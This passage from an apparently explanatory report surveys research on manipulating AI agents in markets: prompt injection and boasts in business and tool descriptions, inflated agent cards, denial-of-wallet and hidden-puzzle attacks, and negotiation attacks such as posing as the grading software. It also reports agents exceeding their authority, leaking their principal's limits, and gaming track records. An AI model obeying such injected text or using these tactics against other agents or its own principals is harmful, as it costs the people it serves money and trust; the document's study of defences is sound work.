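The order of search results mattered less. The leading models chose each of the three listed businesses about equally often, while Qwen3-4B chose the last one 57% of the time in the restaurant market and 67% in the contractor market. However, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark called ACES, in which shopping agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini models chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time.

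### More search results, worse choices

Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. With the longest lists, customers' total gains fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' total gains still fell, from about $1,700 to $1,350.

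The suggested explanation is that contacting more unsuitable businesses gives an agent more text to keep track of and makes it more likely to receive a poor proposal first, which it then accepts. A seller could exploit this by filling the results with irrelevant listings under false names.

### Claims and commands in business descriptions

In another experiment, a business added manipulative text to its description. Some versions used ordinary sales tricks, such as invented awards or popularity, or warnings about rivals' hygiene. Others used prompt injection, in which the text was disguised as a system instruction to choose the business. The stronger injection was disguised as an emergency alert alleging fraud by the rivals. The results below are out of a possible 3 payments.

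| Model | Sales tricks | Injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect, usually under 1 payment to the manipulator | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version cut payments to honest restaurants to about 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | Some increase | Often diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Invented awards and popularity increased payments | Often diverted all payments |

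The remaining model, Qwen3-14B, made too few payments to reveal anything.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the closest tests on newer ones measure the effect of list order rather than arrival order. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five small open-weight models chose the first-listed hotel 88 to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, took account of the content of the listings. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more a seller can charge by adding a marketing cue, also found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers.

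Sellers can exploit the preferences of models that do read the listings, if they know what those preferences are. At a price of around $250 a night, one extra point on a ten-point review score was worth $107 to GPT-5.4 and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family. False reviews could be very profitable here if they were as cheap as on the blockchain registries that Xiong and colleagues studied.

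### Which tool a model calls

Agents choose among tools as well as sellers. A tool is a program that a model can call, for example to look up the weather. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives the model a tool's name, description and accepted inputs, but not its code. A provider that charges per call can therefore earn more by rewriting the description.

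In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that worked identically. When the descriptions were identical too, GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the first-listed tool in 80% of cases and to the second in 14%. Qwen2.5-7B never made a correct call to the second. In every later test, the researchers edited one tool's description and ran the pair in both orders to cancel out this bias. The table shows the number of correct calls to the edited tool divided by the number to the original.

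| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best, with a demand to be used | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A famous company named as the developer | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1 |
| Claim of many users | 1.3 | about 1 |
| Examples of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models. Only the examples give the model information it can use to call the tool, but they affected GPT-4.1 much less than a bare claim of superiority did.

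*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the attack. One model rewrites a tool's name and description, measures how often the victim model chooses it over four similar tools, and tries again for up to ten rounds. The tool's average share of selections rose from about 20% to 82% with DeepSeek's model, 74% with GPT-OSS-20B and 34% with Llama 3.1. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Even without access to the users' requests or the competing tools, the attack reached about 60%, compared with about 80% with access to both. Adding a fixed boast to the end of the description worked better than the automated search on five of the six models, so the attack doesn't require much skill.

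Newer models still respond to details that make no difference to the result. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in August and September 2026, changing one part of a tool's listing at a time. The names and arrangement of the inputs had the largest and most consistent effect. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. Renaming it from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share to between 1 and 10%, while "receiver" left it at 35 to 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an account number instead of an email address, which would be a sensible reason to avoid the tool.

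The models also called a tool more often when its description explained the inputs, and when tools differed only in name, they often chose the first one listed. But when a request required sending a copy to a second recipient and only one tool could send copies, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. This suggests that the models could tell whether a tool was able to do the job, and that the bias appeared when several tools were able to do it.

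### Self-written profiles in the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations find one another and give each other tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, description and skills. An agent reads these cards before it sends out a task, usually with no person checking them.

*Agent In the Middle*, by a tester at the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates how an agent can win a task by exaggerating its abilities in its card. The tester set up four dummy agents and asked a host agent to convert pounds into dollars. One dummy agent was a currency converter, and another had a card that claimed it could do everything well and asked for priority. The host recognised in its reasoning that the converter was the most suitable agent, but it still chose the one with the exaggerated card. An attacker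 who controlled such an agent could read the user's data or return a false exchange rate. The demonstration covers one request to one unnamed model, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

Few public cards seem to attempt this so far. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card stated that anyone recommending cryptocurrency agents should put its own agent first. The reviewers judged only the text, so a card that lied convincingly about its agent's skills would have passed as harmless.

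A digital signature on a card can prove who published it and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) adds that forged cards can redirect tasks despite credentials designed to tie each identity to a principal.

### Changing how offers reach the agent

To remove the advantage of speed, a marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then release them together. This design ensures that no seller that meets the deadline gains by responding sooner, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it. Developers could instead train the agent to be patient. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that faced three buyers with opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, it dealt only with the highest opening bidder, who had a budget of $25.40, and never discovered that another buyer had $40.11.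 After training, it asked all three for the list price of $34.99 before settling on one. A deadline is safer in an open market, where customers' agents vary in quality.

Even when all offers arrive together, their order on the page can matter. Shuffling them gives equally good sellers an equal chance, and Sneh and colleagues shuffled tools in their experiments for this reason. But shuffling doesn't make the agent compare the offers. A model that always takes the first of three shuffled offers picks the best one only a third of the time, and a seller with several names gets several places in the shuffle. Asking the model twice, the second time with the order reversed, would at least show when the order decided the answer.

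If the requirements are definite, an ordinary program can make the choice without a language model by discarding every offer that fails a requirement and taking the cheapest of the rest. Bansal and colleagues calculated the best possible result in their market this way, but they used the true prices and features, while a real buyer has only the sellers' claims about them.

### Cleaning up the descriptions

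A marketplace could replace free text with fixed fields for price, delivery time and supported functions. That would leave no room for boasts or commands, but Li and colleagues' results show that the fields themselves can influence a model's choice. The marketplace would have to use the same field names and layout for all sellers and check the values they enter.

Sneh and colleagues tested a milder remedy, rewriting descriptions in neutral language. The table shows the average share of calls that went to the manipulated tool. A fair share would be 20%.

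| Model choosing the tool | No defence | Neutral rewriting | Neutral rewriting, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% |

Rewriting worked better against the fixed boast, which fell from 89% to 23% on Grok 3 Mini. It removes praise more easily than false facts, because a false claim that a tool has 100,000 users can be stated neutrally. A filter for unnatural text failed because the manipulated descriptions read, if anything, more smoothly than the originals.

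A marketplace can also have a separate model screen profile cards before the hiring agent sees them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues added ten types of manipulation to 60 harmless real cards. The best screener, GPT-5.5, caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On the 310 cards from the internet, it caught 25 of the 28 that the reviewers distrusted but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the harmless cards. The researchers didn't measure whether the altered cards would have won any tasks, so it isn't known how much harm the screening would prevent.

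### Judging agents by their results

Another approach is to ignore what agents say about themselves. Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, built a system that assigns tasks without reading any descriptions. Each agent first answers a set of trusted test questions. It scores +1 for a correct answer without unauthorised tool use, and −1 otherwise. The system turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fits a linear formula that predicts each agent's score from the vector. For a new task with vector $z$, it calculates

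$$s = W^{*} z$$

where $W^{*}$ holds the fitted weights and $s$ contains one predicted score per agent. The agent with the highest score gets the task.

On a standard set of exam questions, agents with manipulated descriptions won the task in 0.2 to 2.4% of cases, compared with more than 73% under a system that reads descriptions. The low figure is expected because the formula doesn't use the descriptions. An agent that behaves differently after the test is a harder problem. For example, a seller could pass with an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheap one. Alsheich and colleagues catch agents that misbehave when they see a trigger word, but their test questions include the trigger words.

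Records of real work are harder to fake than a one-off test, but agents can still game them. The simplest way is to choose easy jobs. Suppose two agents have each done 100 jobs:

| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 90, with 98% success | 10, with 50% success | 93% |
| Agent E | 10, with 99% success | 90, with 70% success | 73% |

Agent E is better at both kinds of job, but D has the better overall score. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) avoids this error by estimating each agent's success rate on each skill from records of past runs.

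An agent can also build up a good record and then exploit it. If it does 95 one-dollar jobs well and then takes the money for five 200-dollar jobs without doing them, it still has a 95% success rate. Weighting jobs by value would cut the score to about 9%, but only after the theft, and the agent can then start again under a new name. Making new agents start with small jobs would at least delay the next theft. Agents can also inflate these scores by reviewing themselves from second accounts.

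### Auctions that charge for broken promises

A scoring auction ranks offers by quality as well as price. If sellers lose nothing when they break a promise, they will all promise perfect quality. One remedy from auction theory is to make the payment depend on the result.

Suppose a successful job is worth $V$ to the buyer. Seller $i$ reports its cost $c_i$ and its probability of success $q_i$, and gets the score

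$$s_i = q_i V - c_i$$

The highest score wins. Let $s'$ be the second-highest. The winner receives $V - s'$ if it succeeds and pays $s'$ if it fails. Its expected profit is $q_i V - s' - c_i$, where $q_i$ is its true probability of success and $c_i$ is its true cost. That is its true score minus $s'$, so winning is worthwhile only when its true score is the highest. As in the second-price auction, a seller acting alone can't gain by misreporting.

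Take a job worth $100 to the buyer and three sellers:

| Seller | Cost | Chance of success | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $30 | 90% | 60 |
| G | $20 | 70% | 50 |
| H | $5 | 40% | 35 |

If all three are honest, F wins. It receives $50 if it succeeds and pays $50 if it fails, for an expected profit of $10. If H claims that it always succeeds, its score rises to 95 and it wins. But H receives $40 for success and pays $60 for failure, so it loses $25 on average.

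None of the experiments described here tested such an auction with language-model agents. The auction requires a reliable way to tell whether the job succeeded, and sellers that can estimate their own chances of success and can pay if they fail. If H could disappear after a failure without paying, its false claim would earn it $11 on average instead of losing it $25.

The auction remains open to bribery, like other second-price designs. F could raise its expected profit from $10 to $25, before the cost of the bribe, by paying G to stay out.

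## Making agents waste or give away their budgets

Bribing a rival to stay out of an auction takes money, but using up the rival's budget may take almost none. In the GPU auction, B would gain 90 dollars if A didn't bid, because B would win at C's bid of 150. Bribing A would cost B at least 60 dollars. But if A can spend only 20 dollars a night on the language model it runs on, and stops working when that runs out, B can keep nearly all of the 90 dollars by making A use up the 20 before the auction closes. An attacker who wants money instead of the GPU block can try to talk an agent into accepting a bad price.

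### How a short message becomes a large bill

Model providers usually charge for every token a model reads or writes. When an agent calls a tool, the result normally stays in the conversation, which the model rereads in full at the next call. A hostile tool can exploit this by sending long results that lead the agent to ask for more. Security researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the cost. If the first call contains $P$ tokens and each tool result adds $T$, an agent that makes $N$ calls pays to read this many tokens:

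$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\, T$$

Suppose $P$ and $T$ are both 1,000, and reading costs 2 dollars per million tokens. An honest tool lets the agent finish in three calls.

| Calls | Tokens the tool sends | Tokens the victim pays to read | Victim's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | $0.01 |
| 20 | 19,000 | 210,000 | $0.42 |
| 40 | 39,000 | 820,000 | $1.64 |

Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill, and 48 sessions of 20 calls would use up A's 20 dollars. In practice the bill may be lower, because many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed. The attacker can send the same filler to every victim at almost no cost.

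Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six families of models. In the most extreme session, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as in its first call. That ratio exaggerates the damage, since a first call can be very short and any session with several calls has a ratio above one. At list prices, the median attack session cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of nine ordinary sessions cost more than 2.5 cents, but they involved a different task. In a matched comparison of only four calls, the simplest attack raised the cost by 25 to 31%, so most of the damage comes from prolonging the session.

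### Hidden puzzles, slow tools and floods

Many models work through a problem in "reasoning tokens" before they answer. Users often can't see these tokens, but whoever runs the application pays for them. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in texts that a model would retrieve to answer a question. The model used extra reasoning tokens to solve the puzzle, then answered the question, usually about as accurately as it did without the puzzle, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

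An attacker writes such a page once, and it can affect every agent that reads it. On one set of questions, GPT-5 used about 3,050 extra reasoning tokens per question, which cost about 3 cents per question at 10 dollars per million tokens. At that rate, if agents read the page 100,000 times, their operators pay about 3,050 dollars.

Newer models are not more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710 reasoning tokens per question and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in "skill files", which tell coding agents how to do a particular kind of job. The agents did much more reasoning, though their programs still passed every test.

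Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied a tool that returns its result only after the agent has made several long calls. The attack worked and the agent still completed its task in 76 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. The table gives reasoning tokens for the puzzles and all output tokens for the slow tool.

| Attack | Model or agent | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Increase |
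|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in a retrieved text | o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| Puzzle in a skill file | Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
| Puzzle in a skill file | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |
| Puzzle in a skill file | OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |
| Slow tool | Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× |
| Slow tool | Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× |

The slow tool also roughly halved the speed of other users' jobs on a shared server, so in a GPU pool even agents that never call the tool could lose computing time.

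Loops can have the same effect. A tool that keeps returning errors can make an agent retry over and over, and two agents that always reply to each other can continue until one runs out of money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 software projects for building agents, and notes that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases show that agents can overspend badly without an attacker, and an attacker would only have to trigger the same faults on purpose. Because the cases come from public bug reports, they don't show how common the problem is.

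An attacker can waste an agent's budget without tricking it, by flooding it with messages. An agent that accepts proposals from strangers has to read each one before it can reject it. Suppose that reading a 1,000-token proposal costs 0.2 cents and writing a 500-token reply costs 0.5 cents. Reading and replying to 10,000 copies of one worthless proposal would then cost the recipient 70 dollars, and about 2,900 copies would exhaust A's nightly budget.

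### Talking agents into bad deals

An agent that can grant refunds or agree to prices can lose far more money in one message than it spends on tokens. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, as customer-service agents in ten areas of business. In 100 scripts, a customer tried to get a concession that company policy didn't allow. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and DeepSeek v3.2 gave in most often. The most reliable technique was to split a forbidden request into parts that each looked harmless.

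The test covered only the agent's first reply, and the agents had no tools, so none of them actually paid a refund. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged all the replies, including their own.

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) measured losses directly and had a program repeatedly rewrite the attacker's instructions, keeping the versions that earned the most against a particular target. The program had no list of known attacks and used only the attacker's profit as feedback.

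In one of their four games, two agents divide 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 units of profit to share. If they don't agree, both get zero. The table shows average profits over 20 games per model. The last column shows the effect of a defence that adds rules to the target's instructions.

| Target | Attacker, before learning | Attacker, after learning | Target, after attacker learns | Target, with added rules |
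|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B let the attacker have 95 of the 100 units and lost 25, although it could have refused and lost nothing. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often. Its profit and the attacker's together averaged only 26, which implies that they made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games. In those games, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 units on average.

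Some attackers lied about how the target was being graded. In a negotiation over a day's use of a GPU, the seller had a cost of 40 dollars and had asked for 45. The buyer posed as the testing software, claimed that haggling would lower the seller's score, and offered 18. No such score existed, and a seller that believed the claim and accepted the offer would lose 22 dollars. In an auction where both bidders valued the item at 30, an attacker sent a false notice that any bid above 3 was invalid. If the GPU pool lets bidders message one another, a rival could use the same kind of lie to keep A's bid low without paying a bribe.

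Most of the learned tactics were closer to ordinary hard bargaining, such as setting false deadlines and inventing constraints, so a filter that looks for injected commands would probably miss many of them.

To create the added rules, Wang and colleagues gave each target model transcripts of its worst defeats and had it write a short list of lessons. With these lessons in its instructions, every target made a profit against the same attacker, but each still earned less than half of the 20 units an even split would have given it. An attacker can also learn again, and in a minority of cases the rules then needed further rounds of revision.

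#### Giving away the limit

Agents can also lose money by revealing how much their principal would accept. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models in 1,435 negotiations over matters such as refunds, bills and second-hand sales. The principal gave the agent a limit, a range of offers that required approval, and sometimes documents to protect. The other side was a program with fixed rules. If the agent revealed its limit, the program offered exactly that amount and did not improve on it.

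A negotiation counted as faithful if the agent reached a permitted deal, or made no deal when no permitted one was possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing protected information. The language models negotiated faithfully in 6 to 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based agent. The comparison somewhat favors the rule-based agent because its author knew how the scenarios were built. The language models also ran with little or no reasoning, and the test included none of the leading proprietary models.

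Reaching a deal was a poor sign of success, because 48% of the 13,755 agreements the models made involved at least one breach of duty. Each model revealed the limit in between 2% and 80% of its negotiations, and all but one revealed it more often than they accepted terms beyond it.

When the rule-based agent added one sentence stating its limit, its average share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. For example, if A may pay up to 100 dollars for data cleaning and the best price it could get is 60, it would pay 100 dollars instead of 72. A real seller might not exploit the information so ruthlessly. Proprietary models can make this mistake too. *Loyal Agents* reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget during a rental negotiation, and that training reduced such leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters.

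False urgency had no clear effect on the models in Liu's test, but it was one of the tactics Wang and colleagues' attackers learned to use. Liu used the same tactics against every model, while Wang and colleagues adapted the attack to each target. A model that resists fixed tactics may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker that can practise against it.

### Spending caps

An instruction to be frugal is a weak limit, because an attacker can persuade the model to ignore it. A program placed between the agent and the model provider can enforce a firmer one. Before each call, the program reserves the most that the call could cost, and it blocks the call if the budget can't cover that amount. Afterwards it returns any unused amount to the budget.

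Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance first. Suppose 10 dollars remain and three sub-agents are each about to spend 8. If all three check the balance before any of them spends, they will spend 24 dollars in total. Khan reproduced this kind of error in 30 out of 30 runs, and prevented it in all 30 by letting only one sub-agent use the balance at a time. Khan also warns that the usual limit on a model's output may not cover hidden reasoning tokens. A puzzle like those in *OverThink* could therefore cost more than the program had reserved.

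A cap limits the loss, but an attacker can still use up everything below it. Zhou and colleagues found that their slow tool usually still worked under tight limits and consumed as much of the allowance as it could. If A stops at 20 dollars, B's attack costs A those 20 dollars and the 60 it would have gained in the auction. The cap turns an attack on A's money into a denial of service, in which A's principal can no longer use the agent.

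Tight caps also interrupt legitimate work. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a fixed cap of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 such jobs, each with nine of its ten steps complete. A more flexible rule released up to 16 cents as a separate program confirmed progress. Under that rule, 22 jobs finished and the cap stopped none, though the extra money alone might explain the difference.

A should therefore keep the money for essential actions separate from the money it spends on reading. This is easy in a second-price auction, because A's best bid is what the item is worth to A. An ordinary program can submit A's bid of $300 even if the language model has used up its allowance.

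Separate caps for each task also limit the damage. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each subtask a budget that retrying doesn't renew. A trusted program checks that each subtask is complete before the next can start. Interrupted subtasks can draw on a shared recovery fund, which also can't be renewed. Suppose A divides its $20 into ten subtasks of $1.50 each and a recovery fund of $5. A hostile tool in one subtask can waste at most $6.50, leaving $13.50 for the other nine. But if those nine need the result of the attacked one, the whole job still fails.

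A cap for each counterparty works similarly unless the attacker uses false identities. If A spends at most 50 cents on any one stranger, an attacker with 40 identities can still use up all 20 dollars. A also needs a limit on its total spending on strangers, and enough money outside that limit to deal with partners it already knows.

Agents can also be designed to lose less money to each attack. Zhang and colleagues used a program to replace old tool results with short summaries, without another model call. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another, compared with 2 of 12 when the program deleted those results. The researchers also combined spending limits with an alarm for conversations that grew unusually fast. This combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed, and the alarm went off in only 2 of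 1,050 harmless runs. Replayed attacks can't adapt, but attacks that the researchers designed to stay below the alarm's threshold still hit one of the other limits by the time they had cost about 10 cents.

Paraphrasing retrieved text can disrupt puzzles hidden in it. Kumar and colleagues describe existing defences as largely ineffective, but in their small test, paraphrasing cut reasoning from 3,710 tokens to 250 for puzzles that weren't tailored to the surrounding text. Accuracy was 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. For tailored puzzles, reasoning remained about 50% above normal after paraphrasing, and accuracy fell to 40%.

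### Making the sender pay

A flood works because sending a proposal costs almost nothing. If A charges 1 cent to read each one, the sender pays 100 dollars for the 10,000 worthless proposals, which more than covers the 70 dollars A spends processing them. The fee has to go towards A's budget, because if the marketplace keeps it, B could still exhaust A's 20 dollars by paying about 29 dollars in fees, much less than the 90 dollars B stands to gain.

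An honest seller that sends many proposals might object to paying for each one. The marketplace could charge a larger fee and refund it when a proposal meets basic conditions, such as offering the requested service at a price within the stated range. Suppose the fee is 5 cents, and the marketplace refunds it for 98% of honest proposals and 10% of worthless ones. On average, an honest proposal then costs its sender 0.1 cents, and a worthless one costs 4.5 cents.

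If the recipient keeps forfeited fees, it shouldn't decide on refunds, because it could earn money by rejecting good proposals. An ordinary program should check whether proposals meet the refund conditions, since a language model would have to spend tokens on every one. Even then, an attacker could get its fees back by sending proposals that meet the conditions but that it doesn't intend to honour, and the recipient would still have spent tokens reading them.

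Fees on incoming messages don't help when A itself opens a harmful web page or calls a slow tool. A could instead agree on a fixed price with the tool's owner and deduct the cost of any calls beyond an agreed number. The owner would then pay for delays, but this requires a contract and a reliable record of the calls. None of the experiments above tested such fees or deductions, so it is unclear how well language-model agents would handle them.

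### Price limits outside the model

A program can also block bad deals. In the game over 100 units, a rule that rejected any share below 30 would have prevented every loss in the table. In customer service, the refund system could check the order record and pay only what the policy allows, even if the model has offered more. Requests for exceptions would go to a person.

Liu tested a program of this kind with one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The program stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the overall rate of faithful negotiations didn't change significantly. It checked the agent's actions but not its messages, so the model could still reveal the limit.

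One remedy is to keep the exact limit from the model. The model would negotiate towards a target price, and the program would approve or reject each deal without giving a reason. The model couldn't then state the limit, but the other side could still narrow it down by making a series of offers and seeing which ones failed. The model might also turn down an acceptable deal because it doesn't know the limit.

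A price limit blocks only the worst deals. If A may pay up to 100 dollars for a job it could have bought for 60, the program will approve a price of 100, and A's principal will lose 40 dollars.

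## Deposits, penalties and rewards for reporting

Spending caps and price limits don't stop an agent from taking money to keep quiet about a rival's false claim. Few allocation rules are bribe-proof, so a pool may have to accept that corrupt deals are possible and try to make them unprofitable. It can reward whoever exposes a deal and take money from those who joined it. Somebody then has to decide which accusations are true, and an agent can bribe or deceive that judge too.

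### Paying a supervisor more than the bribe

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard theory in 1986. An earlier, less formal version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), describes an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and a worker whom the supervisor watches. If all payments are visible, the principal can get the supervisor's information cheaply, because a supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to lie. If payments can be secret, a worker who would lose from a bad report can share the savings with the supervisor in return for a favourable one. In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, but the employer sees only that the worker has delivered the output. The engineer can always understate the number of faults, so secret payments make the engineer's reports worthless.

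The 1986 model limits what the supervisor can do. It finds either hard evidence, which it can hide but not invent, or nothing. A reward for producing the evidence can then compete with a bribe for hiding it. Cont, in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, restates the model and allows for losses when money changes hands secretly. If silence is worth $G$ to the worker and the supervisor keeps only a fraction $k$ of any bribe, the reward $w$ must satisfy

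$$w \ge kG$$

Suppose the GPU pool has a supervisor agent that compares job logs with the hours that agents asked for. It finds that B claimed 80 hours for a job that takes 40. The extra 40 hours are worth about 140 dollars to B, so B will pay up to 140 dollars for the supervisor's silence. If hiding the payment uses up 40% of it, the bribe is worth 84 dollars to the supervisor, so a reward of 84 dollars for reporting is enough. Without that loss, the reward would have to be 140 dollars. Programs that pay each other through a smart contract may lose very little, so a cautious pool operator would assume that $k$ is close to 1.

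Penalties raise the amount a caught agent will pay for the supervisor's silence. If B also forfeits a deposit of 500 dollars when the supervisor reports it, B will pay up to 640 dollars once caught, and the reward has to rise to 384 dollars, which the deposit covers. If the supervisor received the full value of the bribe, the reward would have to be 640 dollars. The deposit would cover 500 dollars of that, and the pool would have to add the 140 dollars it saves by recovering the hours.

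The pool could also make its allocation depend less on the report. Suppose it gives 60 hours to any agent whose claim of 80 it can't confirm. B's silence is then worth 20 hours, or about 70 dollars, and the reward falls to 42 dollars. But an agent that really needs 80 hours gets only 60 whenever the supervisor finds nothing. The principal in Cont's model faces the same trade-off, and asks for less effort from less productive workers partly to keep bribes small.

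A worker can also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They find that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information at a low cost. In the example without a deposit, suppose a check costs the supervisor 10 dollars and finds the evidence half the time. With a reward of 84 dollars, checking earns the supervisor a net 32 dollars on average. B expects to lose 70 dollars from a check, so it can offer up to 70 dollars to prevent one, and that payment is worth 42 dollars to the supervisor. The reward must rise to 104 dollars for checking to earn the supervisor the same 42 dollars.

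How well these measures work depends on whether the evidence can be forged. Cont shows that if the supervisor and the worker can forge evidence together, the principal is no better off than if it had only the supervisor's word. If the supervisor also makes mistakes sometimes, it is useless to the principal when bribes lose no value in transfer, or when they lose some but the supervisor's observations are too unreliable. A pool should therefore have its scheduler sign the job logs, so that a supervisor can withhold a log but not alter it.

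### Rewards that invite extortion

*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) points out that a reward for catching offenders can also lead to false accusations. A police officer who earns a bonus for each drunk driver caught has less reason to take a bribe from one. But an officer who earns a bonus for each driver caught running a red light may accuse a driver who stopped, or demand money in exchange for not making the accusation.

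In this model, the supervisor can find evidence that a worker worked, evidence that it shirked, or nothing. The supervisor can hide evidence alone but needs the worker's help to forge it. Suppose a worker earns 100 dollars if the supervisor shows evidence of work. When the supervisor finds nothing, the two can forge that evidence and split the money. The principal could prevent this by paying the supervisor 100 dollars for admitting that it found nothing. But a supervisor with real evidence of work could then hide it and collect the 100 dollars, or threaten to do so unless the worker pays.

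Khalil and colleagues prove that the principal should never tolerate extortion but should sometimes tolerate bribery. Extortion takes money from workers who did what they were asked, which weakens their reason to do it. A bribe at least costs the worker money. If the worker has to give the supervisor 50 dollars of a 100-dollar reward for forged evidence, it still earns more when the evidence is real, so it still has a reason to work hard. This reasoning doesn't apply if the worker has all the bargaining power, because the bribe then costs it almost nothing.

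Agents that evaluate one another face the same problem. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) proposes a one-way chain of evaluators, beginning with the agent whose task the principal can monitor most easily. Its analysis leaves out collusion, but it notes that if agents can make side payments, each evaluator needs incentives strong enough to outweigh the largest bribe from below. The paper also suggests assigning evaluators randomly and confidentially, to keep the chain from favouring familiar tasks. Confidentiality should also make bribery harder, since an agent wouldn't know whom to pay.

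### Deposits that pay the informer

A pool can also give the members of a corrupt deal a reason to report one another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed such a scheme for robots that share tasks. Every agent deposits $D$ when it joins. If one of $n$ colluding agents reports the others, it receives their deposits, a total of $(n-1)D$. Only the first valid report earns the reward.

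Suppose two agents have each deposited 1,000 dollars and would each make an extra 600 dollars by colluding. The table shows what one of them gains or loses. If both report, each is equally likely to be first, and the slower one loses its joining deposit.

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This agent stays silent | +600 | −1,000 |
| This agent reports | +1,000 | 0 on average |

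Reporting is a dominant strategy here, because the deposit is larger than the profit from collusion. Liu and colleagues state a stricter condition for $M$ tasks that each bring a profit of $u$:

$$D \ge \frac{M}{2}\,u$$

The deposit covers the worst case, in which two agents take all the tasks and each earns half of the total profit. An informer in a larger group collects more deposits and gives up a smaller share of the tasks, so a smaller deposit is enough.

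The main simulation had 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each. If all of that were profit, the condition would require a deposit of 50,000, but the simulation used only 1,000. A smaller deposit can still work, because the condition treats the informer as giving up all its income. If the informer keeps what it would have earned honestly, the deposit only has to exceed the extra profit from colluding. Honest agents earned about 7,000 in the simulation, so a deposit of 1,000 should break up a pair unless collusion raises each member's income by more than about 14%. On the other hand, the condition leaves out what colluders save by skipping work they are paid for.

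#### How colluders could respond

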